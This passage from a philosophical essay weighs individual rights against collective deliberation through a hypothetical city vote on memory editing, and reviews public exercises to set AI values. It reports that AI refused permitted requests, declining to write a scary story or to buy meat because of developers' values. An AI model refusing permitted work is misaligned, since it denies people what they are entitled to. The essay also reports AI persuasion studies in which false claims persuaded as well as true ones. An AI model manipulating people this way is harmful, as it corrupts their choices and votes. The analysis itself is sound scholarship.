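- It *aims at consensus*. The participants look for reasons that would persuade everyone who is willing to act on the results of such a discussion.

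Cohen doesn't promise that they will find such reasons. If they don't, they vote under some form of majority rule. So the ban could still pass by 900 to 100, but the 900 would first have to give reasons that the 100 could take seriously. "It makes us uneasy" is a poor reason, and "You may forget what you promised us" is a better one. This approach treats preferences about other people's lives less harshly than Ronald Dworkin's, which doesn't count them, though some of the 900 will use a respectable argument to justify what is really distaste.

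How far this protects the 100 depends on what deliberation requires. Cohen argues that freedom of expression is more than a majority preference, because deliberation is impossible without it. That argument doesn't cover memory editing, since people can deliberate without it. In a later essay he defends religious liberty by arguing that a believer can't reasonably accept a law that treats her most serious obligations as ordinary preferences. This might help a resident whose faith tells her to forgive wrongs and forget them, but it is less clear that it helps one who only wants to sleep better.

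No real meeting satisfies the equality condition. In Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), a commenter responds to Cohen's remark that he assumes away inequalities of power to describe an ideal. The commenter argues that anyone correcting a real discussion for power would have to restrain the powerful only when they were wrong, and so would need to know the answer before the discussion began. This goes too far, since a chairman can give everybody five minutes without knowing who is right. But the objection has some force when one side's advantage is that it argues better. If the clinic can afford an excellent advocate and the 900 can't, silencing the advocate also deprives the residents of her good arguments.

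### Agreement for different reasons

Rawls came to think that free people will always disagree about religion and about morality as a whole. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he therefore looked for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different worldviews support the same basic principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. Waldron illustrates this with religious toleration. Some Christians support it because they think each person must answer to God for her own beliefs, Kantians because they value autonomy, and followers of Mill because they want individuality and a free exchange of ideas.

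Rawls contrasts this with a *modus vivendi*, a compromise that each side accepts only because it is expedient. Suppose the 900 allow memory editing because the 100 threaten to strike. If AI takes over the strikers' work, the 900 no longer have a reason to keep the deal, whereas people who allowed memory editing because they believe a person's memory is her own would still have that reason. Advanced AI would therefore make the difference between moral agreement and compromise matter much more.

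Wide enough moral agreement is hard to find. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) object that everyone in Waldron's example is some kind of liberal. They also report his view that the different routes lead to slightly different kinds of toleration, which differ in exactly the disputes where people need the principle. This could easily happen in the city. A Christian who believes she must answer to God for her life may conclude that nobody should erase the memory of a sin, while a follower of Mill would leave that choice to the sinner. They would vote on opposite sides even though both accept that a person's memory is her own.

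### Where preferences come from

Many deliberative democrats have a more damaging objection to the rights-first view. People's preferences come from their circumstances and from talking to others, so a society that takes those preferences as given gives authority to whatever produced them.

The philosopher Jon Elster described one way this happens in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, because the fox has adjusted what he wants to what he can get, without noticing. A useful test is whether the fox wants the grapes again once he can reach them. If he does, his preference was adaptive. Someone who has eaten plenty of grapes and prefers plums will still prefer plums when grapes become easier to get.

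Amartya Sen has the same worry about people who have been poor or subordinate for so long that they no longer wish for much. He cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which almost half of the widowers but only about one in forty of the widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. There is little reason to believe the widows were healthier. They had probably learned not to expect good health, or not to say when they lacked it. A government that relied on these reports would have directed medical care mainly to the men.

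Both sides of the city's dispute might have adaptive preferences. Perhaps all but 100 residents don't want memory editing because they grew up without it and never thought of grief as optional. Or perhaps the 100 want it because their employers give them only two days off after a death in the family, and they would rather grieve if they had the time.

Cohen gives an example that shows why inspecting people's minds for these distortions isn't enough. A Stoic slave sees that he can't escape, so he deliberately trains himself to want a slave's life. He has thought about his desires more carefully than most free people have. The problem is his master's power over him, which he could never find by examining his own desires.

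The objection seriously weakens the idea that society should simply satisfy individuals' preferences. It does less to weaken individual rights, because a resident's right to decide about her own memory doesn't depend on how she came to want what she wants. If it did, somebody would have to separate authentic wishes from adapted ones, and the 900 would readily take on that role. Deliberation is a better remedy because residents listen to one another's reasons and each decides whether to change her own mind, though these conversations can distort preferences too.

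### An AI that out-argues debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that measured how much AI can change people's minds. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly matched each participant with an AI or a human, without saying which, who argued for the proposal by text, typically for about 15 minutes. Afterward, participants rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

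The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, 87 people who had come through a tournament that began with 1,154, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group. The AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.6 more than the tournament winners and 8.2 more than the ordinary members of the public. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the persuader's group.

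In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they improved by only about one point, which may have been chance. Limiting the AI's speed and length made far more difference than this coaching. The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When held to roughly the debaters' pace and word count, it did no better than the coached debaters.

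Its advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims in a normal conversation and about 12 when slowed down. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much they changed people's minds, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants hardly noticed the difference. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was only 0.05.

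The AI also persuaded people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI competed with 18 professional fundraisers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21.

Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They also detected no effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a resident may be harder to persuade if a relative has already told her what to think.

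Even so, an effect of this size could reverse the city's vote. If all 900 supporters of the ban talked to such an AI and 48% of them changed sides, the ban would lose by 532 to 468. If human persuaders changed the minds of 34%, the top of their range, the ban would still pass by 594 to 406. Feelings about memory may be harder to shift than opinions about British policy, so these figures are only illustrative. Many of the converts would probably return to their original view within a year, but the city would already have decided.

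### Manipulated choices and manipulated votes

The AI in these experiments may not have manipulated anyone. The researchers had told it to persuade by giving information, which is what Habermas and Cohen want people to do for one another, and some of the models were more accurate than the humans. If every claim had been true and relevant, the participants would have had little reason to object. But if someone can win a debate by making three times as many claims, true or false, the quality of the arguments doesn't decide who wins.

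Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that equal access to the best systems wouldn't make such a debate equal. The companies that build them can still decide which positions the systems will argue for. That would be a very large difference in power, and in Cohen's ideal discussion, differences in power don't affect anyone's chances of being heard.

Suppose the clinic's AI misleads 40 residents into accepting edits they would otherwise have refused, and the council's AI misleads 450 residents into supporting the ban. A rights-first argument for the edits then can't rest on the 40 residents' wishes, and a consensus-first argument for the ban can't rest on the 450 votes, because an agreement produced by misleading people is worth no more than a preference produced that way. Manipulation therefore undermines both private choice and deliberation, so replacing one with the other doesn't solve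 the problem.

But the 40 edits mostly affect the people who have them, whereas the 450 votes help to bind everyone. Someone could control the city's policy by misleading a few hundred swing voters, but to control what happens to each person's memory she would have to mislead each person. This is a reason to leave decisions with individuals. On the other hand, the clinic's AI talks to each customer in private, while the council's claims are public, so a sceptical resident can check them.

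Since the effects fade, a city could hold a second vote, and a clinic could ask for a second request, six months after the first. Either delay would probably catch many decisions that people made under the influence of one conversation. It would do little if the AI kept talking to them during those months, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The city might also limit how fast and at what length an AI may argue in public. Such limits removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters, but residents would also lose accurate information.

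Rights give grounds for objecting to manipulation that preferences don't. If the clinic's AI lied to a resident about what the edit would remove, her consent wasn't valid, and the clinic has wronged her even if she is delighted with the result, because her right to decide includes a right not to be deceived about the decision. A deliberative democrat can raise a similar objection to deception before a vote, but must show that it affected the outcome or the fairness of the whole discussion, which is harder to establish for 1,000 people than for one.

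### The agreement people would have reached

Both Habermas and Cohen ask what people *could* agree to, so actual agreement may seem unnecessary. Suppose the city's AI simulates the 1,000 residents discussing memory editing for a year under Cohen's four conditions, with no persuasive advisers and no inequality of power. If it predicts that all of them would accept edits after a three-month waiting period, the council could adopt that rule the same afternoon.

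The philosopher Cristina Lafont observes that "deliberative" and "democratic" don't obviously mean the same thing, so people who value both may one day have to choose between them. The simulated year would be excellent deliberation, but the residents would have done none of it. A law can be good for people who had no part in making it, but Lafont thinks democrats should want laws to be both good for the people and made by them.

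The simulation's report is also hard to trust for practical reasons. The outcome of a discussion can depend on who speaks first or on a story someone happens to remember, so a hundred honestly run simulations might end in several different agreements, and whoever chose among them would be making the law. The engineers would also have to decide which of the residents' traits were distortions to remove and which were part of who they are. Yudkowsky's plan for extrapolating what humanity would want has this problem on a larger scale.

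An agreement that people have actually reached is not always legitimate either, since they may have agreed out of exhaustion, or because a minority feared its neighbours. It would be better to give the residents the simulation's most promising proposals, with the reasons for and against, and see whether they accept any of them. The Habermas Machine, an AI that drafts statements for a group to endorse, at least leaves the endorsing to real people. The proposals gain their authority when the residents accept them, and a resident's refusal counts even if the AI predicted agreement.

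### Doing without consensus

All of this assumes that consensus is worth aiming at, which the philosopher Nicholas Rescher disputed in his 1993 book *Pluralism*. People's different experiences give them different evidence, so they can rationally reach different conclusions. Rescher thought agreement was therefore neither a sign of good reasoning nor something that a decent society needs. His 1995 chapter "Is Consensus Required for a Benign Social Order?" recommends acquiescence instead. People can go along with an arrangement that none of them considers best, because they all see that the available alternatives are worse.

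A waiting period for memory edits could easily be such an arrangement. The 100 think it insulting and the 900 think it too lax, but both prefer it to another ten years of arguing, and neither group has to change its view of what a memory is. Ordinary politics often works this way, and Rescher seems right that people can cooperate without agreeing on why.

But people also acquiesce when they are frightened. If the 900 who support the ban threatened to expel anyone who resisted it, the 100 who oppose it would probably go along, since losing their homes would be worse. An AI that enforced every rule perfectly could make residents acquiesce in almost anything. Whether a settlement is fair therefore depends on what the 900 were allowed to threaten, which is a question about rights. So Rescher's argument weakens the demand for deliberated agreement, but it makes it more important to establish first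 what people may do to each other.

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks consensus is dangerous as well as unnecessary. In a passage that Dryzek and Niemeyer quote, she says the real threat to democracy is to deny that antagonism is permanent and "aim at a universal rational consensus". The people who lose out then appear to be opposing reason itself. She would rather turn enemies into adversaries, who fight over policy but accept each other's right to fight.

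The American political theorist Iris Marion Young objected to deliberative theory partly because she thought that asking people to speak only about the common good favours those whose interests are already treated as the common good. She also thought that personal stories are often the best evidence marginalised people have. For example, a city might ask 100 residents to deliberate, and one might describe the accident she sees whenever she closes her eyes, only to be thanked and asked whether she has an argument. After six evenings, when most of the residents have stopped coming, the moderator might still announce that the city has reached a consensus.

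An AI moderator could improve deliberation or make it worse. It could notice who had stopped speaking and ask them why, but it could also summarise 1,000 contributions in a way that reduced the objections of 100 participants to "some remaining concerns".

Dryzek and Niemeyer reply that Mouffe doesn't accept every difference either. She rejects differences that subordinate some people to others, so she too needs a standard for which views deserve a respectful hearing. Mouffe largely grants this, and says that pluralist democracy requires some consensus, though a "conflictual" one that people can always reopen. Her warning is still a reason to ask who was missing when people reached an agreement.

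### Agreeing about what is reasonable

Dryzek and Niemeyer propose that people should keep their disagreements and try to agree about which ones are reasonable. They call this meta-consensus. People with different values can recognise each other's values as legitimate without ranking them the same way. Those who disagree about the facts can accept that the other side's beliefs are credible, and those who want different policies can agree about which options are acceptable and what the choice between them is about.

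In the city, the 100 might grant that a shared past is worth protecting, and the 900 might grant that a person should have some control over her own mind. Both groups might accept that the evidence on whether edits change people's characters is unclear, but they would still vote differently.

Agreement about what the choice is about can matter more than it seems. Suppose that discussion has moved many of the original 900, and the residents now rank three policies like this:

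| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **400** | Ban | Waiting period | Free editing |
| **350** | Waiting period | Free editing | Ban |
| **250** | Free editing | Ban | Waiting period |

The 250 dislike the waiting period most because it would put their names on a public register. In votes between two policies at a time, the ban beats the waiting period by 650 to 350, the waiting period beats free editing by 750 to 250, and free editing beats the ban by 600 to 400. Each policy loses to one of the others, so whoever decides the order of the votes decides the result. If the council first puts the ban against the waiting period and then the winner against free editing, the city gets free editing. If the council starts with the waiting period against free editing and then puts the winner against the ban, the city gets the ban.

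Now suppose the city drops the register, and everyone agrees that the question is how easy editing should be. The 250 then prefer the waiting period to a ban, so the waiting period beats the ban by 600 to 400 and free editing by 750 to 250. Nobody's first choice has changed, so the residents agree no more than before about what is best, but a chairman can no longer decide the outcome by choosing the order of the votes.

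Deliberation doesn't always end in a compromise like this. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a road through rainforest in northern Australia. The twelve jurors considered five options, from sealing the road to closing it, and at the start no option was the first choice of more than four of them. By the end, seven wanted to close it. Closing the road had also replaced stabilising it as the option that would have beaten every other in two-way votes. The 100 can't assume that more discussion would move the city towards the middle.

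People can also manipulate what a group agrees a choice is about. Before Australia's debate on becoming a republic, monarchists and republicans who wanted an elected president together attacked the proposed version as a "politician's republic". Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that this is why voters at first arranged the options from elitist to non-elitist. After deliberating, people arranged them from republican to monarchist. A persuasive AI might convince the city that the real choice is between natural and artificial minds, which would make a waiting period look much the same as free editing. Dryzek and Niemeyer would refuse to treat a claim as credible if only partisans had funded the research behind it, but checking this takes time, and an AI can make dozens of claims in a quarter of an hour.

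The hardest case comes from Colorado, where 60 to 70 people met repeatedly to advise the state on HIV and AIDS. They included gay activists, people with AIDS and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. The two sides disagreed about whether AIDS was a public health issue or a moral one. Neither persuaded the other, but they eventually agreed in writing that prevention had to suit communities with "a range of moral perspectives". Their recommendations included moral education in schools, which the activists disliked, and sexually explicit material for gay men, which the Christians disliked. When a late discussion about whether being gay was a choice threatened to wreck the process, the mediator sent everyone home.

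This is an impressive result, and the city might do well to copy it. The 900 might get counselling before every edit and a rule against erasing evidence, and the 100 might get their clinic. But the fundamentalists in Colorado still believed that the state should deny gay people legal protection of their rights. They had accepted only that the activists' values had a place in health policy. Similarly, the 900 could sincerely recognise that the 100 have reasonable values and credible beliefs, and still ban memory editing.

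The 100 would be safer if the residents also agreed that a total ban was not among the acceptable options. Dryzek and Niemeyer note that most theorists want a constitution or the law to set such limits, but that deliberation might produce them too. While that agreement held, it would protect the 100 much as a right does. If it broke down, the 100 would want to say that the ban was still unacceptable, but they could no longer cite the agreement as their reason.

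## What have experiments in public agreement about AI shown?

AI companies have run several experiments in which ordinary people tried to agree on difficult questions. In one, participants voted on whether individual liberty or the common good should come first. Nobody has asked a real city whether a total ban on memory editing would be acceptable.

### A public constitution for a chatbot

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI, in which one AI compares two possible responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a written principle. The developer then trains the chatbot on many such choices. Until then, Anthropic's employees had selected the principles. The company acknowledged in *Collective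 Constitutional AI* that this gave developers an outsized role.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match them by race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in earlier trials had submitted confused or irrelevant rules. This screening probably improved the rules, but it excluded everyone who hadn't been following AI, and AI will affect those people too.

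Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on proposed rules on Polis, an online platform, and could add their own rules after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements it considered duplicate, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275. For example, it removed a rule that the AI should report illegal activity, because the chatbot had no way to report anything.

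The researchers then had to decide which of the 275 counted as agreed. Polis had sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted, one nearly twice as large as the other, so a simple count would have let the larger group win most disputes. They instead used a measure called group-aware consensus. For a statement *s*, it is

GAC(*s*) = P(agree with *s* | first group) × P(agree with *s* | second group)

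A statement that everyone in one group supports and nobody in the other supports scores 0, however large the first group is. The researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723, which requires about 85% agreement in each group if both agree equally. Without a theory of how much agreement should be enough, they chose the cut-off that gave them 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, because they worried that training might fail on a very different text.

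Suppose the city uses this measure, and all 900 support a rule against memory editing while all 100 oppose it. If the software puts the 100 in a group of their own, the rule scores 1 × 0 = 0 and fails. But the software groups people by their votes on every subject, and the 100 may agree on little else. If they are split evenly between two groups of 500, 90% of each group supports the rule, so it scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes.

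So the measure protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough other questions to show up as a group. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority", and it is right in a case like this. Even when the 100 form a group, they can only veto. A rule *permitting* memory edits would also score 0, so the AI would have no instruction either way.

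### What participants decided about liberty

The researchers supplied 21 example statements to start the voting. One was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put personal responsibility and "individual liberty over collective welfare". Neither won enough support across the two groups, so the researchers left both out.

Yet under the final list of 75 principles, the AI should prefer responses that respect human autonomy, invade privacy least, respect human rights to freedom and equality, and encourage the common good. Participants apparently wanted both individual rights and the common good but would not rank them.

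This is weak evidence about whether people accept individual rights as limits on collective decisions. The statement about liberty was extreme, since most defenders of rights would let a majority decide about roads and taxes. The principle on human rights repeats almost word for word an example that the researchers took from Anthropic's constitution, although the demand to respect autonomy seems to have come from participants. Participants were also writing rules for a chatbot, not a legislature, and someone can want a chatbot to respect her autonomy and still think her city should be allowed to ban memory editing.

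Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. The public never voted on how it should weigh autonomy against the common good, which is the most important question for this report.

Participants agreed about most individual rules. On the median statement, one side beat the other by about 75 percentage points. But each person voted on fewer than 40 statements on average, and nobody voted on the finished constitution. Some of the agreement also came easily, because it is hard to object to a principle that favours the response with "the most good qualities" or the one that is "most acceptable".

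One equally harmless-looking principle favours the "least scary" response. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's rules refused, while an otherwise identical model trained on Anthropic's rules wrote one. Both groups had approved the principle, presumably without considering that it would deny a harmless pleasure to people who enjoy ghost stories.

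The two models scored almost the same on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, particularly disability. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle. Without knowing this, the public could not say that it controlled the AI, even if it had written perfect rules.

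In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project called the exercise a success and said it was more excited about the process than the resulting model. The exercise had little effect on Anthropic's products. The company reported adding one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic employees still write the constitution. Anthropic credits Joe Carlsmith, whose essays on boundaries defend people's freedom to differ, with significant parts of the current version. *Claude's new constitution* describes the document as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave.

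Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports that the company has since consulted scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. These people may well have thought harder about ethics than 1,002 survey participants, but they aren't a statistically representative sample of the public, and nobody elected them.

### Ranking a chatbot's answers

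Also in 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, which gave ten outside teams grants to design ways of consulting the public. By February 2025, OpenAI was running its own pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the company's main exercise, which concerned the Model Spec, its written account of how its models should behave.

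OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people who could read English from 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec, each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. An AI then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and OpenAI compared the two sets of rankings.

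People agreed with the AI's ranking about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If OpenAI compared the rankings two responses at a time, an AI that guessed would have agreed with people about half the time, so 80% is less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI also admits that it had trained the ranking AI on data about human preferences, so the AI may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec.

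Researchers and an AI turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, and the company was less willing to change higher-priority rules. Participants had given evidence about what they liked, but the company didn't show them the final proposals, so they neither agreed to the revised rules nor knowingly tolerated them.

Ranking real responses, unlike voting on principles, lets participants see how a principle works in practice. Someone who saw a chatbot refuse to tell a ghost story would have noticed what "least scary" meant. But people judging a single conversation can miss effects on society. A political message tailored to one voter may look helpful, while a million such messages could swing an election. OpenAI says that participants' rankings didn't account for such risks, and that this was one reason it reviewed their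 preferences internally. That concern seems reasonable, though it also gives a company grounds to overrule the public whenever it sees a risk.

OpenAI worked on the preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. It suggested that different people might eventually have different defaults, since no single set of behaviours will suit everyone. It did not ask whether anyone had a *right* to a certain response, and a ranking could not have shown this. A resident would rank an answer the same way whether she preferred it because it was friendly or because it treated her memory as private.

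*Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes collecting people's reasons for their choices, along with the general values they want AI to have. An AI rewrites both as candidate principles and then selects a representative set. This could separate claims about rights from matters of taste, provided the AI's rewriting doesn't blur the distinction.

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, criticise the habit of removing examples on which people disagree from the data used to train AI. They argue that this teaches models to "imitate consensus where no consensus exists". They wrote 91 difficult prompts involving conflicting aims, disagreement or missing information, gave them to four models, and judged that only 13.7% of the 364 responses handled the difficulty properly. The test was small and artificial, and they graded it against their own standard, so the figure is weak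 evidence about AI models in general. But their criticism also applies to the public exercises. Anthropic dropped the statements that divided people and OpenAI set them aside, so part of the consensus both companies found came from how they selected the results, whereas societies mostly need a procedure for questions on which people disagree.

### Statements written by the Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, an AI named after the philosopher, for groups that disagree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested it on small groups in Britain who discussed topics such as Brexit, immigration, the minimum wage and universal childcare. A total of 5,734 people took part in the experiments, which included a citizens' assembly that matched the country's demographics.

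Each participant wrote an opinion. The AI drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, the participants criticised them, and the AI revised them. To choose between drafts, it predicted how each participant would rank them and used a voting rule to combine the predictions. Tessler and colleagues had trained it to maximise the group's approval, so "common ground" in these experiments meant the wording a group's members would rate most highly.

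Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. They found the AI's statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's position, but no better at including the minority's. The AI is named after Habermas, who wanted everyone affected by a norm to be able to accept it. By that standard its success is modest, because a minority would gain little from a mediator that expressed the majority's views more clearly.

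Groups were also less divided after working with the AI, while groups whose members only read one another's opinions were not. So some people changed their minds rather than just accepting the wording. The reason is less clear, since they may have learned something from the process or been persuaded by the AI's writing. The experiments with champion debaters suggest that agreement with an AI's text is not good evidence that its reasons were better.

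People can also endorse the same statement and still be far from agreeing on what to do. Suppose the Habermas Machine writes, "We all value our shared past, and we all want people in distress to get help." All 1,000 residents might sincerely endorse this and still vote 900 to 100 for the ban. The experiments didn't test whether participants would accept individual rights as limits on collective decisions, because immigration and the minimum wage are not usually private matters. Participants also didn't have to live under the statements afterwards.

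*Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post for Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. Neighbours who argue face to face may come to trust one another even if they never agree, and writing to an AI may not have the same effect. A later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, acknowledges that there has been much speculation but relatively little empirical work on how well AI supports deliberation.

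### When does an AI's refusal coerce anyone?

These experiments rest on the assumption that the public should have a say in how AI behaves. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask why it should when experts in ethics might write better rules. They point out that Constitutional AI, a way to train an AI on principles, works the same whether philosophers or the public wrote them.

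One argument for asking the public rather than experts is that people know what is good for them. Another relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, but the theorem can also support a vote among experts. It also assumes that there is a correct answer, and many people want a public vote on AI's values because they doubt that there is one.

Steingrüber and Baum think the best argument for letting the public help write AI's rules is about coercion. If a resident asks her AI assistant to buy meat and it refuses because its developers are vegetarians, the developers have imposed their values on her. They can't justify this by proving that they are right, because reasonable people disagree about meat. The restriction might be legitimate if she and everyone else affected had helped to write the rules.

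But whether she is coerced depends on her alternatives. If she can easily use a different assistant or go to the butcher herself, the refusal coerces her no more than a vegan supermarket does. If every shop in the city accepts orders only from that one assistant, the refusal does coerce her. So a city could avoid the problem without a vote by making sure people can always choose between AIs with different values.

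This turns an argument for public control into a fairly good argument for individual choice. A common rule needs a special justification only where people can't make separate choices, and the residents who want a common rule must first show that this is such a case. Law enforcement is clearly one such case, because a city can't have two AIs enforcing different laws on the same street.

The paper also considers whether experts could justify coercion without claiming to know the truth. The experts might weigh moral views by how likely each is to be correct and choose the option with the highest expected value. Suppose the city's experts are 90% confident that edits are slightly bad (−1) and that banning them does no harm. They give a 10% chance to the view that edits are harmless and a ban is a serious wrong (−20). Permitting edits then has an expected value of 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and banning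 them has 0.1 × (−20) = −2, so the experts permit them, and the 100 get their way without a vote or an established right. But if the experts rated the wrong of a ban at −5, the ban would score −0.5 and they would choose it. The outcome for the 100 would therefore depend on how serious a wrong the experts judged a ban to be, which nobody knows how to measure.

The case for public control also has weaknesses. Any fair vote needs rules that some people may reject, as critics of Waldron also point out. And people who disagree deeply may agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator" that is too vague to guide an AI. The public constitution of 2023 offers some evidence of this, since it includes instructions to choose the "most worthwhile" response and the one with good qualities. Someone has to decide what those words mean, and can impose their own values in doing so.

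### Treating an AI as a voting rule

It would help to be able to test whether an AI responds to the public at all. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose treating an AI system as a social choice function, which is a rule that turns many people's preferences into one outcome. If *X* is a request and *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the stated preferences of *n* people, the AI's output is

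*Y* = *f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ)

Today's systems mostly ignore the *P*s, at least when they answer a request. Bachmann and colleagues suggest checking an AI against conditions that economists have long applied to voting rules:

- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which person holds which preference. An AI can meet this condition by ignoring everyone equally, so it isn't enough.
- *Participation*: nobody ends up with a worse outcome because she stated her preferences. An AI would fail if a resident told it what she was afraid of and it used this to manipulate her.
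- *Unanimity*: the AI follows the Pareto principle when it chooses between available outputs. A stronger version requires it to follow a mere majority in the same way.
- *Pareto efficiency*: the AI also avoids an output if another would be better for somebody and worse for nobody.

No complex AI will meet these conditions every time, so the proposed test counts violations. A tester could run the AI on thousands of requests, with and without the public's preferences. If everyone preferred the outputs produced without those preferences, something would have gone badly wrong. The city would learn far more from this test than from a company's assurance that it had listened to the public.

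The conditions don't help the 100 much, though, because none of them gives a person the final say over her own affairs. An AI that allowed memory edits against the wishes of the 900 would violate the majority version of unanimity. Adding a condition that protects private choices would bring back Sen's conflict between liberty and the Pareto principle. The city would still have to decide whether to add one, although the framework makes that choice easier to see.

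Proportionality requires that a group making up 10% of the people be able to influence at least 10% of the decisions. If the city made ten decisions a year, the 100 should get their way on about one. This would be an improvement for people who always lose. But it might give them longer library hours when they wanted control over their own memories, which a right would have secured directly.

Bachmann and colleagues want collective decisions at every stage of development, beginning with whether to build a system at all. For example, residents could each name the highest error rate they would accept, and the city could adopt the median, which a few extreme answers can't move far. In their model of the finished system, however, the company that controls it decides what *f* is and isn't one of the *n* people. A company could therefore score well on every test and replace *f* the next day.

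### Whom can a sample speak for?

Of the roughly 260 million adults then living in the United States, 1,002 voted on Anthropic's rules. A random sample of that size would estimate public support for a rule to within about 3 percentage points 19 times out of 20, which is good evidence about public opinion. If 80% of such a sample opposed a rule, a company could not credibly claim that the public wanted it.

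The estimate is much less precise for small groups. A group that makes up a tenth of the sample has only about 100 people in it, so the true level of support for a rule among such people could easily be 10 points higher or lower than the estimate. If one person in 1,000 has a condition that makes memory editing vital to her, there is a 37% chance that a random sample of 1,002 contains nobody like her, and then none of the participants would know to raise the subject. These figures understate the problem, because volunteers from a survey company who have been reading about AI are not a random sample.

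Even a perfect sample gives only evidence of what people think, which isn't the same as their permission. If a survey showed that 95% of a hospital's patients would agree to an operation, the surgeon would still have to ask each patient before operating. Participants can waive their own claims to a ghost story or to their memories, but they can't waive anyone else's, however many of them agree. If the 100 have a right to edit their memories, agreement among a sample of the city's residents can't remove it.

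On a matter that really is common, a sample of the public could have authority if the public had given it some in advance. A jury can convict someone because the law gives twelve strangers that power and limits how they may use it. Nobody gave such a power to the people who voted on Anthropic's rules or ranked OpenAI's responses, and Huang and colleagues avoid claiming that their results represent the will of the American public. A sample of 1,002 Americans is even less able to authorise rules for a chatbot that people use in other countries.

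Waldron's losing citizen would want to know how the organisers chose the sample. A fair lottery gives her a decent answer, because she had the same chance of selection as everyone else. But it is a weaker form of equality than a vote, since a one-in-260,000 chance leaves nearly everyone with no part in the decision. Cohen's ideal of free and equal discussion doesn't offer her much either if she wasn't part of the discussion.

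The case for using a sample is stronger when it makes proposals for everyone else to decide on. In 2004, the Canadian province of British Columbia had a citizens' assembly of 160 people, most of them selected at random, study its voting system for most of a year. They recommended a new one almost unanimously. The proposal then went to a referendum, where it needed 60% of the vote and failed with just under 58%. It would have been wrong to assume that people who hadn't spent months studying the question shared the assembly's near-consensus.

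## How could rights and collective decision be combined?

Anyone who wants to combine individual rights with collective decision has to choose which rules to entrench (put beyond the reach of an ordinary vote), who decides everything else, and how people can correct a mistake. British Columbia faced a similar choice when it had to decide, before a vote on a new voting system, how much support the change would need. Most voters wanted the new system, and it failed only because the province had required 60% approval.

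### Markets and elections forever

People may already have most of the institutions they need. In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib argued that markets under democratic government are the best way to run even a civilisation spread across many galaxies. They treat rights of property, contract, speech and voting as details of how markets and democracy work, not as principles that come before either institution. On this view, the test for including a right to edit one's memory would be whether people's lives go better under a system that has it.

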